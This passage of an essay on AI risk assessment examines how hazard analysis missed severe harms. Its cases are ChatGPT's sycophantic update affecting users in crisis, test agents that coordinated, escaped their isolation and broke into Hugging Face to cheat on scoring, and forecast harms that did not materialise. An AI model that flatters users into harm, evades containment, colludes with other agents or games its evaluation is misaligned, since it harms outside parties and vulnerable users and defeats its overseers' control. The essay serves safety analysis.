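The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since any group of 800 million people will include many in crisis. The first figure is especially uncertain because the signs are so rare. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. The system will also have missed some people who were ill.

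Even so, the numbers show how a trial can miss a severe harm that affects many people. Among 10,000 users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Their ratings would barely change the average across all 10,000, and a user whose delusion the model had just confirmed might well give the model a thumbs-up.

Hazard analysis could have exposed the mechanism. The changes in the April update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People may reward agreement, training then makes the model more agreeable, and the agreeable model earns more approval. A similar feedback loop raised the usual dose in the hospitals. A diagram of the training process would also have shown that it included no information about whether users were better off. OpenAI thinks several changes that had looked good separately may have combined to cause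 the problem. Testing each change separately could not show their combined effect.

Experts could have described the people at risk. A psychiatrist asked which users would be most at risk from an agreeable chatbot might quickly have suggested people with mania or paranoid delusions. OpenAI later consulted more than 170 clinicians, and in October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

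It is harder to say how much an earlier test would have revealed. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the October version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. The August model's low score is therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions, and the model might have scored much better on an earlier test written without knowledge of those cases.

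The testers' unease also seems more significant in hindsight than it could have at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates to this model in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they had doubts before every release, this warning carried little information, but ignoring it was a much worse mistake if they had never raised one before.

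### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without access to the open internet, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and credentials.

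*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they gained nothing from the attack, because the scoring system didn't run the check they were trying to fool.

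OpenAI had clearly thought about parts of this outcome. It had tested the barriers around the agents, which existed partly to stop unauthorised internet use. It also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. Neither account shows whether anyone had imagined the full outcome, in which hundreds of agents pool their work and attack an outside company.

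People at OpenAI did see parts of it beforehand. The table draws on OpenAI's longer technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who dealt with the July problems did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to agents in a security test that were using a shared service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
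| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of that service | OpenAI took it offline and tightened access, then resumed security tests on 7 July |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

Assessors missed this outcome for more than one reason. Nobody seems to have imagined the whole of it, and the staff who saw part of it in June judged it not serious enough to stop the test. Small tests would not have revealed it either, because a message board needs other agents to read it. A developer who studied one agent at a time could run the test for months without seeing hundreds cooperate.

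The most promising method would have been to treat the events of 5 July as a near miss and ask how they might have ended worse, as with the volunteer who refused the malicious code. If the agents controlled a shared service and could reach the internet through it, little more was needed for an attack on another company. The team would have needed to know that an agent had already reached the internet in May, but the leaders in charge apparently lacked that kind of information. They might have learned it from a shared register, or from a diagram of who could stop a test and what information reached them.

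Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) accurately reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them, but the warnings are easier to interpret now. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, so an alert about suspicious activity in such a test had an innocent explanation. OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge its staff. It conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a post published the same day.

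Hindsight may also make one of the proposed remedies look more effective than it is. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But during the investigation, OpenAI improved the system's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The system may therefore have benefited from information that was not available in July, so its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would catch a different unexpected one.

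There is little independent evidence about the earlier warnings. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. The events during training in May were outside their scope, so the account of who knew what before the breach comes from OpenAI itself.

### Severe harms that people forecast and did not get

Looking only at disasters makes every ignored warning seem justified. Some severe harms got plenty of attention but did not happen as people had feared.

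In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the largest version because it worried that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

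The delay can explain only a little of this. In August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. From November anybody could download the original, and no wave of misuse followed. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth the trouble for people who could already write spam themselves. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since readers can't easily tell which model wrote a fake review.

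The people who made this list of harms were more wrong about the timing than about the kind of harm. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI described five propaganda campaigns that had used its models, which were by then much better than GPT-2. None of the campaigns had reached a large audience. An assessor would therefore have been right to list propaganda in a risk register as a use of language models, but wrong to expect severe harm from GPT-2 within a year.

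The second example is the elections of 2024. There is no clear case in which a deepfake decided a national election that year, although many commentators had feared that a convincing fake video or recording would decide an election. That January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote.

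In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a speech or make an advertisement. Most of the deceptive deepfakes could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections, although the company had an incentive to report a low number.

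More than 60 countries held national elections that year. If none was decided by a deepfake, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 percent on the chance that a deepfake decides any one election. That is good evidence that decisive fakes are not common, but it is consistent with a chance of 1 percent. The limit also assumes that people would recognise a decisive fake. Journalists were looking hard for viral videos, so they would probably have noticed a decisive one, but a recording shared in private messages could have changed a close result without anyone being able to prove it.

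Precautions probably prevented some fakes, but it's hard to credit them with saving an election. Within weeks of the Biden calls, American regulators ruled that existing law restricted AI voices in automated calls. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the November vote, but nobody knows how many were malicious. People could also get images from other tools with fewer restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that those who wanted to deceive voters did not need AI.

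Comparing places with and without a precaution would give better evidence. GPT-2 offers a rough version of this comparison, because the harm still did not occur after the precaution ended. For the elections, researchers would need to compare similar countries or platforms with different rules.

The people who listed these harms were not necessarily mistaken, because listing an outcome means only that it could happen. If some people made a mistake, they misjudged how likely or how soon it was, or gave up too much to prevent it. Withholding GPT-2 for nine months deprived outside researchers of some time with the model. A permanent ban on such models would have been a far greater loss, and the absence of the harm would have looked like proof that the ban worked.

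### How to score the methods

Three failures and two false alarms are too few to show which method is best. The sample is also skewed towards dramatic cases, which people remember, and it leaves out any accident that a good hazard analysis prevented.

The AI studies of STPA and the experiments with prompting tools do not show whether these methods would have caught the harms, because none of them tracked which harms later occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues come closer by comparing company filings with later incidents, but the filings do not record how the companies found the risks.

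A fair test of STPA needs to give teams equal hours and compare their predictions with later accidents. The same test could include the other methods. Each team would seal and date its list of possible harms before the system's release. Judges who did not know which method had produced each list would then look for matches, using a rule fixed in advance for what counts as one. "The taxi could injure someone" should not count as predicting that a taxi would drag a pedestrian while pulling over. The judges would also record how many entries revealed no real problem and how much work it took to investigate them, because otherwise the test would favor the longest list.

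This question is hard to answer mainly because severe surprises are rare. If one method caught 60 percent of them and another caught 30 percent, researchers would need roughly 40 surprises to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. If each system had a 2 percent chance of a severe surprise per year, they would have to follow 2,000 systems for a year to expect that many.

Studying near misses would give an answer sooner, because they are more common than disasters. OpenAI had at least three chances to record one before the Hugging Face breach. A study could check whether each method had predicted near misses, assuming that methods good at finding near misses are also good at finding disasters. That assumption seems reasonable for failures like the robotaxi's, where the same mistake at a lower speed or on an empty street would have hurt nobody. It is less reasonable for a harm like the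 drifting dose, which might produce no near misses before somebody noticed the damaged kidneys.
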